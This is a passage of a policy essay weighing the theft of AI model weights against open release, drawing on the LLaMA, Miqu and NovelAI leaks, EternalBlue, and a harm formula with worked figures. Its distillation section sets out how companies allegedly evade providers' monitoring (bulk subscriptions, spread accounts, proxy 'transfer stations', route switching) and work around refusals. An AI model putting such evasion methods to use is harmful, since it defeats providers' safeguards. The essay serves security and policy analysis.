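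Early access protects people even if nobody has noticed a theft, as long as defenders get the model before the thief uses it. If somebody steals a model months before launch, when only the developer's staff can use it, the thief may be able to attack before any outside defender has seen it. A developer that discovered the theft could give defenders access sooner, but the SolarWinds case suggests that it might not find out.

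Hugging Face's experience suggests that defenders need more than ordinary access to a closed model, because safeguards that stop criminals can also stop investigators. The developer has to vet defenders and relax the restrictions for them before an emergency. It also has to keep the group small or guard their access well. Each partner and contractor gives intruders another way in, as Anthropic found when outsiders used Mythos on the day it was announced.

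Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the government's order, any defender who relied on them lost access too. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. A downloaded or stolen model would have kept working throughout.

In biology, early access would do much less to make up for a theft. Vaccine researchers could use the model to prepare for viruses an attacker might choose, but they might prepare for the wrong virus, and they would still need trials, factories and clinics.

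## When does a theft have the same effect as a release?

How closely a theft resembles an open release depends mostly on what happens to the weights afterwards. If the thief posts them online, anyone with the hardware to run the model can use it, as in an open release. If the thief keeps them secret, the theft adds one holder, although that holder may be a whole government.

| What happens to the stolen files | Who might do it | What holds them back | Who can use the model afterwards |
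|---|---|---|---|
| The thief publishes them | Insiders, activists, extortionists | Fear of prison; for a state, diplomatic cost and the loss of its advantage | Anyone with the hardware, for good |
| The thief sells copies | Criminals, insiders | Few buyers, any of whom can resell | The thief and the buyers |
| The thief sells access | Criminals | The need for chips, and the risk that the developer or the police find the service | Any customer, until the service closes |
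| Somebody robs the thief | Rival states, criminals, the thief's own staff | The thief's security | Whoever the second thief lets in |
| The thief releases an altered model under another name | A company or a state-backed laboratory | Traces of the original that could expose the theft | Anyone with the hardware, for good |

### Publishing the files

Governments have the strongest reasons not to publish a stolen model, since publishing it would anger the country they robbed and arm their rivals. Activists would publish at once if they could get the files. Banerjee thinks activists might be able to steal them if AI made attacking computers far easier than defending them, but isn't worried even then, because governments would be the more dangerous thieves. That makes sense for espionage, but activists would pose the greater risk of the model spreading.

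In three well-known cases somebody published a developer's model without permission, but only one began with a break-in. The victim was NovelAI, an online service for writing stories and making pictures with AI, run by the American company Anlatan. Anlatan launched the image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into the company's systems, and its source code and image model were soon circulating online. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but they were presumably thinking of leading general-purpose models rather than a small company's image generator.

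On 30 November, eight weeks after the break-in, Anlatan (2022) sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. The notice covered one user's repository (a shared folder of code) and 23 copies that other people had made of it. The repository linked to the leaked files and included part of Anlatan's server software. All 24 repositories had "4chan" (an anonymous message board) and "lowvram" in their names. "Low VRAM" means that a program suits graphics cards with little memory, so by then people were sharing versions meant for home computers. Anlatan told GitHub that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

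Anlatan also complained to Google about a notebook, a shareable page of code, that distributed the leaked files. The complaint appears in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face discussion about alleged copyright infringement by Anything V3, a popular image model. A commenter there claims that the publisher of Anything V3 confessed to infringement. In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use?*, the user ryuuusyutumodelleaked made a similar complaint about another model on the site, citing a notice that Anlatan had sent to Google on 12 November. These accusations are anonymous and unproven. If they are true, part of the stolen model remained in new models with other names, which are much harder to find and remove than plain copies.

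Meta's LLaMA spread faster. On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the language model, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so no single website has to host it. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly across the internet, and somebody asked Meta to add it to its GitHub page.

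*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that the head of Hugging Face had posted about one of them. On 20 March, 17 days after the link appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against llama-dl, a repository it accused of helping people download the model. GitHub's staff applied the notice to all 403 repositories copied from llama-dl, because there were more than 100 and Meta alleged that most or all of them infringed its rights.

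The notice covered those pages on GitHub but could not remove the torrents or the files already on people's computers. Meta's spokesperson defended giving the model to approved researchers, saying the policy balanced responsibility and openness. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

The third model, Miqu, appeared around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. Somebody put a link on 4chan the same day. The files were compressed, and at 4 bits per parameter the model's 70 billion parameters would have taken about 35 GB. Another user soon shared a version converted back to the uncompressed format, which makes fine-tuning easier but can't restore the precision that compression removed.

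People suspected the model came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's own models. Within days Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He called the model an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He did not demand its removal and seems to have commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

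Sella Nevo doesn't consider the Llama or Miqu leak a serious security failure. He told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving Llama to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway, and that Mistral had been fairly lax with Miqu. Both cases are therefore weak evidence about whether someone could steal a well-guarded frontier model. They are much better evidence of what happens once the files are out, since a file is equally easy to copy whether or not its owner guarded it.

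A frontier model would be a much larger download, but still a feasible one. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, one terabyte takes about 22 hours. A person would also need a large disk. After a day or two, the developer could not realistically recover every copy.

### How a leak still differs from a release

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told CyberScoop that the leak had left Llama "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no authorised way to use it, while any malicious person who looked for it could find it. Companies and universities generally avoid files they have no licence to use. An open release gives the model to legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

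The difference between theft and release matters more for a very large model, because few people can run one themselves and most would rely on a hosting company. A reputable host would not risk a lawsuit from the developer by offering stolen weights. A leaked model with a trillion parameters would therefore reach fewer casual users than an open one of the same size. Criminal groups could still rent or buy a server, or use a host that didn't check where the weights came from.

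A leak may also lack the code needed to run the model. Llama's users had the code Meta had published for running it, and NovelAI's intruder took the company's code along with the model. If someone leaked only the weights of a closed frontier model, others would have to work out the rest of its design. Many engineers would try, and they could share whatever worked, so this would probably delay the spread by weeks at most.

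### Selling copies or access

A thief who sells copies spreads the model slowly. The likeliest buyers are governments trying to reach the frontier, and there are few of those. A buyer would have the same reasons as any other government to keep quiet. But each buyer is another place from which the files can escape. If ten organisations held them and each had a 5 percent chance of losing them in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be:

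1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The 5 percent figure is an illustration. A careful intelligence agency might do better, and a criminal group that bought the files to make money might do much worse.

Instead of selling copies, a thief could run the model and charge for access. Banerjee doubts that this would be profitable because the thief couldn't match the developer's prices. The objection is weaker for criminals, since they could offer answers without refusals, which the developer won't sell. Their customers would need no hardware and almost no skill, so a service might bring a very large stolen model to more people than a leak would.

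A service is also easier to shut down. The developer could pose as a customer and test for the stolen model with the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests training into a model in advance. The police could then look for the servers. Customers would not have the weights, so they would lose access when the service closed, and the thief would see all their requests until then. Criminals who run an open-weight model themselves avoid both problems.

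### When somebody robs the thief

A government that steals a model and wants to keep it secret still has to guard it. It will want its engineers, laboratories and spies to use the model, and any of them could leak it. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees applies to the thief's staff as much as to the developer's.

Nobody has publicly documented such a second theft of an AI model, but something similar happened to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had written EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Microsoft's software to break into Windows computers. For several years it didn't tell Microsoft about the flaw, because it wanted to keep using it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other tools from the same source. Outsiders still don't know who the group was or how it got the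 tools.

Attackers used EternalBlue within a month. On 12 May the WannaCry worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, began encrypting people's files and demanding ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers around the world and caused losses estimated at up to $4 billion. The main suspect is the Lazarus Group, which many governments link to North Korea. On 27 June a second attack, NotPetya, hit banks, ministries and electricity companies, mostly in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia. In about ten weeks, two other attackers, probably both states, had used a secret American tool to damage civilian computers on a large scale.

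The NSA had a strong interest in secrecy and far more experience keeping secrets than an AI company, but it still lost its tool. A government holding stolen weights could lose them in the same way. Two governments could also steal from the same developer independently. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that while the Russian group was inside the networks of SolarWinds' customers, China was using a vulnerability in SolarWinds to get into several government agencies. He called the overlap partly a coincidence but said such attacks aren't rare.

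EternalBlue is a poor guide to stolen weights in several respects. Microsoft could fix the flaw, and the worst damage fell on people who hadn't installed the update. A developer can't remotely fix a stolen model, although companies can repair weaknesses that the model finds. EternalBlue was also a small file that ran on almost any computer, whereas a frontier model needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a rented one. It was nearly ready to use, while a model only helps with an attack that somebody still has to plan.

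Another difference is that EternalBlue stayed valuable for years because hardly anybody else knew of the flaw, whereas a stolen model's lead would probably last only months. If a government stole a model and then lost it to a leaker, the leak could matter a great deal two months after the theft but would add little after two years.

### Giving the model another name

A thief might retrain the stolen model slightly, rename it and release it as its own work. A struggling AI company could gain a reputation this way, and a state-backed laboratory could present the model as a national achievement. People could then use the stolen model's abilities without knowing about the theft, and businesses that would refuse to use a leaked file might adopt it.

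The thief would risk exposure. Miqu's new name hid its origin for only a few days. Mensch also said Mistral had watermarked the copy, though he didn't explain what kind of watermark it was. Watermarks can help a company prove that a model is its own or find out which customer leaked it, but neither discovery removes the files from anyone's computer. Their main use is to deter thieves who have a reputation to protect.

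More retraining would make these traces harder to detect. A thief who knew about a planted phrase could try to train it out of the model. Distilling the stolen model into a new one would hide its origin more thoroughly, because the new model would have its own weights and perhaps a different architecture. Distillation would take more computing power, though, and the new model would probably be less capable. The developer might then notice a resemblance without being able to prove theft, especially since many companies already train their models on each other's outputs.

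### Copying abilities without the weights

Distillation can also make a closed model's abilities public without a theft of weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation. He argued that this lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

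On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew. Several of the companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish their models' weights.

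According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. They send requests through the American companies' own services, through cloud providers and through middlemen called "transfer stations", which hide the country a request comes from. If a provider blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies then check the quality of the answers, in case the provider has deliberately spoiled them. They train their own models on the good ones.

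Spreading requests over many accounts makes the activity hard to spot. According to Just Security, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could also reach.

China rejected the accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment. The advisory came out weeks before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, and the visit went ahead. So being caught at distillation has had limited diplomatic consequences so far. Stealing the weights themselves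 would be a more serious offence, but a government that denied it might face limited consequences too.

The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download. These details don't refute the main accusation, which American developers had made before, but they make it risky to rely on the lists to decide which model learned what from which.

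In one entry directly relevant to the spread of dangerous abilities, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 in July. If the agencies are right, some of a leading closed model's ability was available for download within weeks of its launch.

K3 did not get all of it, since it completed no browser attacks in UK AISI and CAISI's test that July, unlike the best closed models. Distillers can learn only from the answers they receive, so they have nothing to copy when the service refuses to help with an attack. They try to get around these refusals, but a thief with the weights can remove them.

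Dario Amodei likewise wrote in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips. He considers a distilling company's ties to an authoritarian state far more important than whether it publishes the weights. He may be right about competition between governments, but publication matters most for misuse by criminals because it gives them a copy of the weights.

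Chinese companies seem likely to keep publishing their model weights. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If the companies do keep publishing, the abilities they distill from other models will often end up in models that anyone can download, whereas a government that had stolen weights would probably hide them.

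Developers can do more about distillation than about a theft that has already happened, because they can monitor and restrict the accounts used for distillation but not someone who already has the weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately. CISA and other agencies suggest subtly changing the answers that suspects receive or secretly moving them to a weaker model. A legitimate customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

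### A test

A theft has roughly the same effect on misuse as a release if the stolen files are public, outsiders can run them, the necessary tools exist, and nobody had already published an equally good model. Unlike the others, the last condition concerns how much danger the spread adds. An open release would also add little danger if an equally good model were already public.

| Case | Were the files public? | Could outsiders run them? | Did the tools exist? | Was an equal model already public? |
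|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Yes | Yes, on home computers | Yes | Partly |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Yes | Yes, at least the smaller sizes | Yes | No |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Yes | Yes, on a powerful home computer | Yes | Nearly |
| EternalBlue, April 2017 | Yes | Yes, on almost any computer | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Only through Anthropic's systems | Not needed | No |
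| Distillation of closed models since 2024 | No, but some of the new models' were | Yes, in the case of those new models | Yes | It varies |

The LLaMA leak meets the conditions most clearly. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public, and within weeks anyone who wanted it could get it. Its smallest version takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for a home computer. The leak therefore had about the same effect as a release, except on people who respected the licence. The leak no longer mattered much after Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023.

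NovelAI's leak spread just as freely but added less. Anlatan had built NovelAI's image generator on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published that August, so people already had a similar model and the programs to run it. They gained NovelAI's improvements, which mattered mostly to people making the kind of illustrations it specialised in. The loss was more serious for Anlatan, which charged for those improvements.

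Miqu, a model leaked from Mistral, also gave criminals few new options because it was only a small improvement on a model that was already free. In most early tests by users, it did as well as or better than Mixtral, the best model Mistral had already published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

EternalBlue meets every condition, and it caused damage within weeks of its leak. Most of the harm occurred because only a small group had previously had anything like it. A leaked AI model would cause comparable harm only if it could also do something dangerous that no public model could.

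The group that used Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 never had the model's weights, so its access was nothing like a release. A theft by a government that kept the weights hidden would also differ from a release, because the danger would come from one powerful holder rather than thousands of unknown ones. It could still be extremely dangerous, and in one respect worse than a release, because defenders would have no copy of the weights and no warning.

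If somebody publicly leaked the best closed model of late 2026, engineers would need some time to make the usual programs work with it. Anyone who could spend $50 an hour on a server could then run it, assuming it had about a trillion parameters. No open model would match its measured hacking ability for about half a year. For most of that time, the leak would help criminals about as much as an open release would, although fewer casual users would have access because no reputable host would offer the model. After that, the leak would matter mainly for skills that the developers of open models had deliberately left out, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

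## If weights may be stolen anyway, does keeping them closed achieve anything?

Some of the best-known supporters of open models argue that secrecy is bound to fail. They say that if a hostile government will steal a closed model anyway, keeping the weights private only denies the model to honest people, so the developer may as well publish it. Whether this is right depends on how likely theft is and what the thief would do with the weights. Supporters have discussed the likelihood of theft at length but have said very little about what would happen afterward.

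### Who makes the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the standard argument against closed weights in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", an essay published in July 2024 alongside the open-weight model Llama 3.1. He wrote that America's adversaries are very good at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy, and that most technology companies are far from being able to make such theft harder. He thought that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's rivals would probably have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would go without. He made the same point in an interview at the time, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*.

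Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had criticised the security of AI companies four months earlier. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he compared the race to build advanced AI with the race for the atomic bomb, in which Soviet spies got into Los Alamos. He concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately. He later said that he didn't want this and was mostly mocking OpenAI's move to closed development.

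Later that month, in a conversation that a16z published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen said that anyone could steal a company's code by getting a cleaner to put a USB stick into a machine at 3 a.m. He drew on the computer security principle that hiding a program's code leaves its flaws in place for whoever gets hold of it, so it is safer to publish the code and design the program to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

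That principle suits software that guards something, such as a bank's login page, because an attacker who has read the code still lacks the password. It doesn't apply to model weights, because the weights are what the attacker wants. A criminal who downloads a model can use it at once, no matter how many honest people have inspected it.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, made a different argument in July 2026, in reply to Dario Amodei's post on open-weight models. He considers AI potentially very dangerous but ranks open-weight models as the mildest of its risks. He argues that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and bad intentions could leak. Developers release open models after testing, and after similarly capable models have been on sale for some time. He therefore thinks the real risk is leaks from inside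 the leading companies.

His claim about testing is too generous. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, found no common standard for when a developer should publish a model. After minimal checks, one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Meta, for example, released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

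Sanfilippo's argument supports guarding closed models better, not publishing them. He says a leak would put the world "back in the situation of open models", which is alarming only if wide access to the leaked model would be dangerous.

### How hard are weights to protect?

Lennart Heim, whose colleagues wrote RAND's 2024 study of weight security, rejected Zuckerberg's pessimism in comments that thezvi quotes. He argued that weights are easier to defend than code or research ideas because they take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a company can more easily detect and prevent their removal. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each.

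Zuckerberg's thumb drive and Heim's large transfer involve different kinds of thieves. An alarm on large transfers may catch an intruder working from abroad but not an employee who can plug in a drive, though a company can limit how many employees are able to do that.

Arthur Breitman, a technology entrepreneur whom thezvi also quotes, pointed out that China hasn't managed to copy several important military technologies, such as the propellers of nuclear submarines. The comparison helps only a little, because someone who steals the plans for a propeller still has to learn how to make it, whereas a copied model is already finished.

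More recent evidence shows that outsiders do get into AI companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026, describes staff complaints that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of many unrelated projects. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a model from an OpenAI competitor to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached that repository. In October, the Justice Department announced charges accusing an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

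A federal jury had convicted a former Google employee that January of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal chat. In all these cases the intruders took or sought code, documents or conversations. OpenAI says its main repository doesn't contain model weights and that it keeps its most sensitive work under strict access controls. Outsiders can't check this, but it fits Heim's view that a company can protect weights even when it loses other secrets.

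a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), written by Andreessen's business partner, takes the opposite view: Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". Nationality is a poor guide to which employee will steal something, as the charges against the Saudi engineer suggest, and AI companies can keep weights from most of their staff whatever passports they hold.

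Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that security is poor but concluded that AI companies should lock down. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". His later essay series Situational Awareness argues that the trillions America will invest in AI will be wasted if China can steal the weights or the key technical ideas, and it criticizes the companies for measuring their security against that of random start-ups. As thezvi points out, even Meta, which publishes its weights, protects many of its internal methods, which would make little sense if companies could keep nothing secret.

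In another reply to Zuckerberg, thezvi argues that if nobody can ever protect a model, every dangerous model will reach America's enemies and probably the whole internet. Anyone who believes this should want to stop companies from building dangerous models at all, because it will be too late once they exist. Zuckerberg's conclusion that companies should publish their models follows only if the models are not very dangerous, and in that case theft hardly matters either.

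### A formula for the comparison

Even if theft were certain, Heim saw a fundamental difference between a thief who exploits a model in secret and a developer who gives it to the world. He also asked about attackers other than states. The following formula compares the harm from publishing a model with the harm to expect if its developer tries to keep it closed:

harm added by release = H(release) − p × [q × H(release) + (1 − q) × H(theft)]

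H(release) is the harm people would do with the published model beyond what they could do without it. H(theft) is the extra harm a thief would do while keeping the files private. p is the chance that someone steals the weights during the lead window, while they still offer more than any downloadable model. q is the chance that a thief's copy becomes public, for instance because the thief posts it or someone else steals it.

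The square brackets contain the average harm after a theft. The files become public with chance q, causing the same harm as a release, and stay private with chance 1 − q, causing harm H(theft). Multiplying by p gives the expected harm from a model whose developer tries to keep it closed. Subtracting this from H(release) leaves the harm that publication adds. The formula omits misuse through the developer's own service because that could happen either way.

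Zuckerberg's case for publishing rests on a high p. But if theft is certain (p = 1), the formula shortens to:

harm added by release = (1 − q) × [H(release) − H(theft)]

Keeping weights closed achieves nothing only if every stolen copy becomes public, or if a single secret thief does as much harm as everyone together could do with open weights. Anyone who argues that the risk of theft makes closure pointless would have to show one or the other.

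### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures and arbitrary units, that publishing a model would add 400 units of harm, with 100 coming through five states (20 each), 200 through criminal groups and 100 through individuals. If one of those states stole the model and kept it secret, the theft would add 20.

Suppose also that theft is very likely (p = 0.9) and that one stolen copy in ten becomes public (q = 0.1). The average harm after a theft is 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 20 = 58 units, so the expected harm from trying to keep the model closed is 0.9 × 58, or about 52 units. Publishing it would still add 400 − 52, or about 348 units of harm.

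| Chance of theft (p) | Chance that the copy becomes public (q) | Expected harm if the developer keeps the model closed | Harm added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 29 | 371 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 52 | 348 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 380 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 210 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 326 | 74 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 0 |

Raising the chance of theft from one half to nine tenths lowers the harm added by release by only 23 units. If the chance of theft stays at nine tenths, raising the chance that stolen weights are published from one tenth to nine tenths lowers it by another 274. Even when only one stolen copy in ten is published, those copies account for 40 of the 58 units of harm expected from a theft. In this example, a developer should worry particularly about thieves who would publish the weights, such as an aggrieved employee or an extortionist, even if a foreign intelligence agency is more likely to steal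 them.

Zuckerberg was thinking of several rival governments, so suppose instead that all five states steal the model and none leaks it. H(theft) rises to 100, and release still adds 300 units, all through criminals and individuals who could not have stolen it.

### What would reverse the ranking

Hardening a model before release is one way to make publication the less harmful choice. At these figures, hardening would have to cut the harm of release twentyfold, from 400 units to 20, to match the harm of one state's secret theft. A smaller cut would match the expected harm of keeping an unhardened model closed, because that includes the chance that a stolen copy becomes public. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, that expected harm is 52 units, so a cut of just under eightfold would be enough.

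No experiment has shown harm falling by that much. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* made dangerous retraining much harder, but an attacker who needs ten times as much training doesn't necessarily do a tenth of the harm. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as another possible way to make open models safer.

A developer could also harden a model and keep it closed. If hardening cut both kinds of harm twentyfold, to 20 units for a release and one for a secret theft, the expected harm from keeping the model closed would fall to about 2.6 units, compared with 20 from publishing it. So hardening can make a published model safer than an unhardened closed one, but it isn't by itself a reason to publish.

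The ranking can also change if a stolen model is far more capable than anything people can download. For example, one company might publish a model barely better than those already online, adding 10 units of harm, while a government steals another company's unreleased model and uses it to speed up weapons research, adding 60.

A model could even do more harm if only a thief has it than if everyone does. Suppose a government stole a model and used it to gain a military advantage that would disappear if its neighbours had the model too, and that this made H(theft) 600 units. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the harm added by release would be minus 122 units, so publishing would be safer. This is the strongest argument for publishing a model that somebody will steal anyway. It is weaker when the thief's main rival is the country where the developer works, because that country already has the model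 and its government could share it with allies without publishing it.

Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that such a government secretly trains for its army and security services. No decision about American weights would prevent that, so he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China to make such a model harder to train.

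### Subtracting the benefit to defenders

A release also helps some people to prevent harm. If B stands for the harm that defenders would prevent because of the release, beyond what they could prevent if the developer kept the weights closed, the formula becomes:

net harm added by release = H(release) − p × [q × H(release) + (1 − q) × H(theft)] − B

With the figures above, publishing would be the better choice only if B exceeded 348 units, or 87 percent of the 400 that the release causes. B is probably small in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer than a software fix, but it could be large in hacking. antirez argues that when a developer leaves volunteer open-source maintainers out of its security programme, they miss flaws they could otherwise find, while attackers will still find ways to get strong models. Giving more of these volunteers early access to a closed model would provide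 part of this benefit without publishing the weights, and so reduce B.

Zuckerberg expected widespread AI to favour defenders because large institutions could use it on a larger scale than small attackers, as Meta does when it protects its social networks. In thezvi's view, Meta succeeds there because its tools are better than the attackers', an advantage it would lose if both sides had the same model. Defenders' greater computing power might still be enough, but Zuckerberg offered no evidence that it would be.

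These terms leave out the ordinary usefulness of open models. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national GDPs in the long run, and say that few studies have measured the economic effect of open-weight models. A government might reasonably accept some added harm in return for cheaper AI and more research.

### Rare catastrophes, partial thefts and better security

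An average can hide the worst outcome. If a release had a one in a thousand chance of leading to a catastrophe of a million units, again using invented figures, that would add 1,000 units to H(release), two and a half times everything else in the example. Nobody can estimate such a small chance well, so the formula's exact answer may give a false sense of precision.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander expects small disasters to come before large ones. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and he notes that the median death toll of the non-government attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so that, for example, somebody will kill two people with anthrax instead of one. He expects governments to respond by panicking and banning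 open-weight models.

He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that a small attack might not happen in time. He doesn't address the further problem that a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but couldn't recall the model the attacker had used.

The formula also treats theft as something that either happens or doesn't. But a thief may take an unfinished checkpoint, or copy the weights only weeks before an open model catches up, and two governments may each steal a copy. An analyst could estimate the chance of success and the harm separately for each kind of thief, but would then have to guess many more numbers.

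Finally, the developer partly controls p. RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and running a programme against insider threats. In the example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the expected harm of keeping the model closed from 52 units to about 17. Security takes time as well as money, and Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so fierce that AI leaders put speed ahead of security. But a company can change its priorities. The Indian Express also reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one person familiar with the matter.

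### What each view means for policy

People who think theft is nearly certain and release would do little harm want governments to restrict open models as little as possible. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg called for removing hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the argument about theft. It argues that the greater danger is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty.

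Those who think theft is likely but preventable, including Aschenbrenner and RAND, want governments and companies to spend more on protecting the weights. Sanfilippo partly agrees, and wants strong common rules for security inside AI companies. He also wants a joint safety organisation with experts from around the world, recognised by the governments where the leading companies work, because he thinks no company should judge alone whether its own model is safe enough.

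Some proposals combine better protection with more publication. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, suggests giving AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. In the formula's terms, cooperation would lower p for the strongest closed models, and the evaluation would keep H(release) low for the published ones. The institute accepts that few models may be at once strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' trade secrets.

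Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that China doesn't dominate the field. Özcan and colleagues would base each release decision on how safe the developer can show the model to be, widening access to models that pass and restricting access to those that pose credible threats. Alexander would do nothing yet. He thinks open-weight AI probably won't last, but that campaigning against it before a first disaster would use up political goodwill and fail.

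Amodei's tests would be mandatory for both open and closed models, but less capable models would be exempt. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to work, and he thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks with AI.

In 2026, the American government asked for voluntary tests before release only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempted American open-weight models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). The exemption may matter little while most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but if an American open model caught up with the frontier, its developer could publish it without a government test.

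Testing both open and closed models would give better estimates of H(release) and, to some extent, of H(theft), since testing a model without safeguards shows roughly what a thief would get. It would not help estimate p or q, which depend on security and on who the thief is. Tests shortly before launch would also come too late if someone stole the model while only the company's staff were using it. To cover that period, a developer would have to test the model and secure its weights before using it internally.
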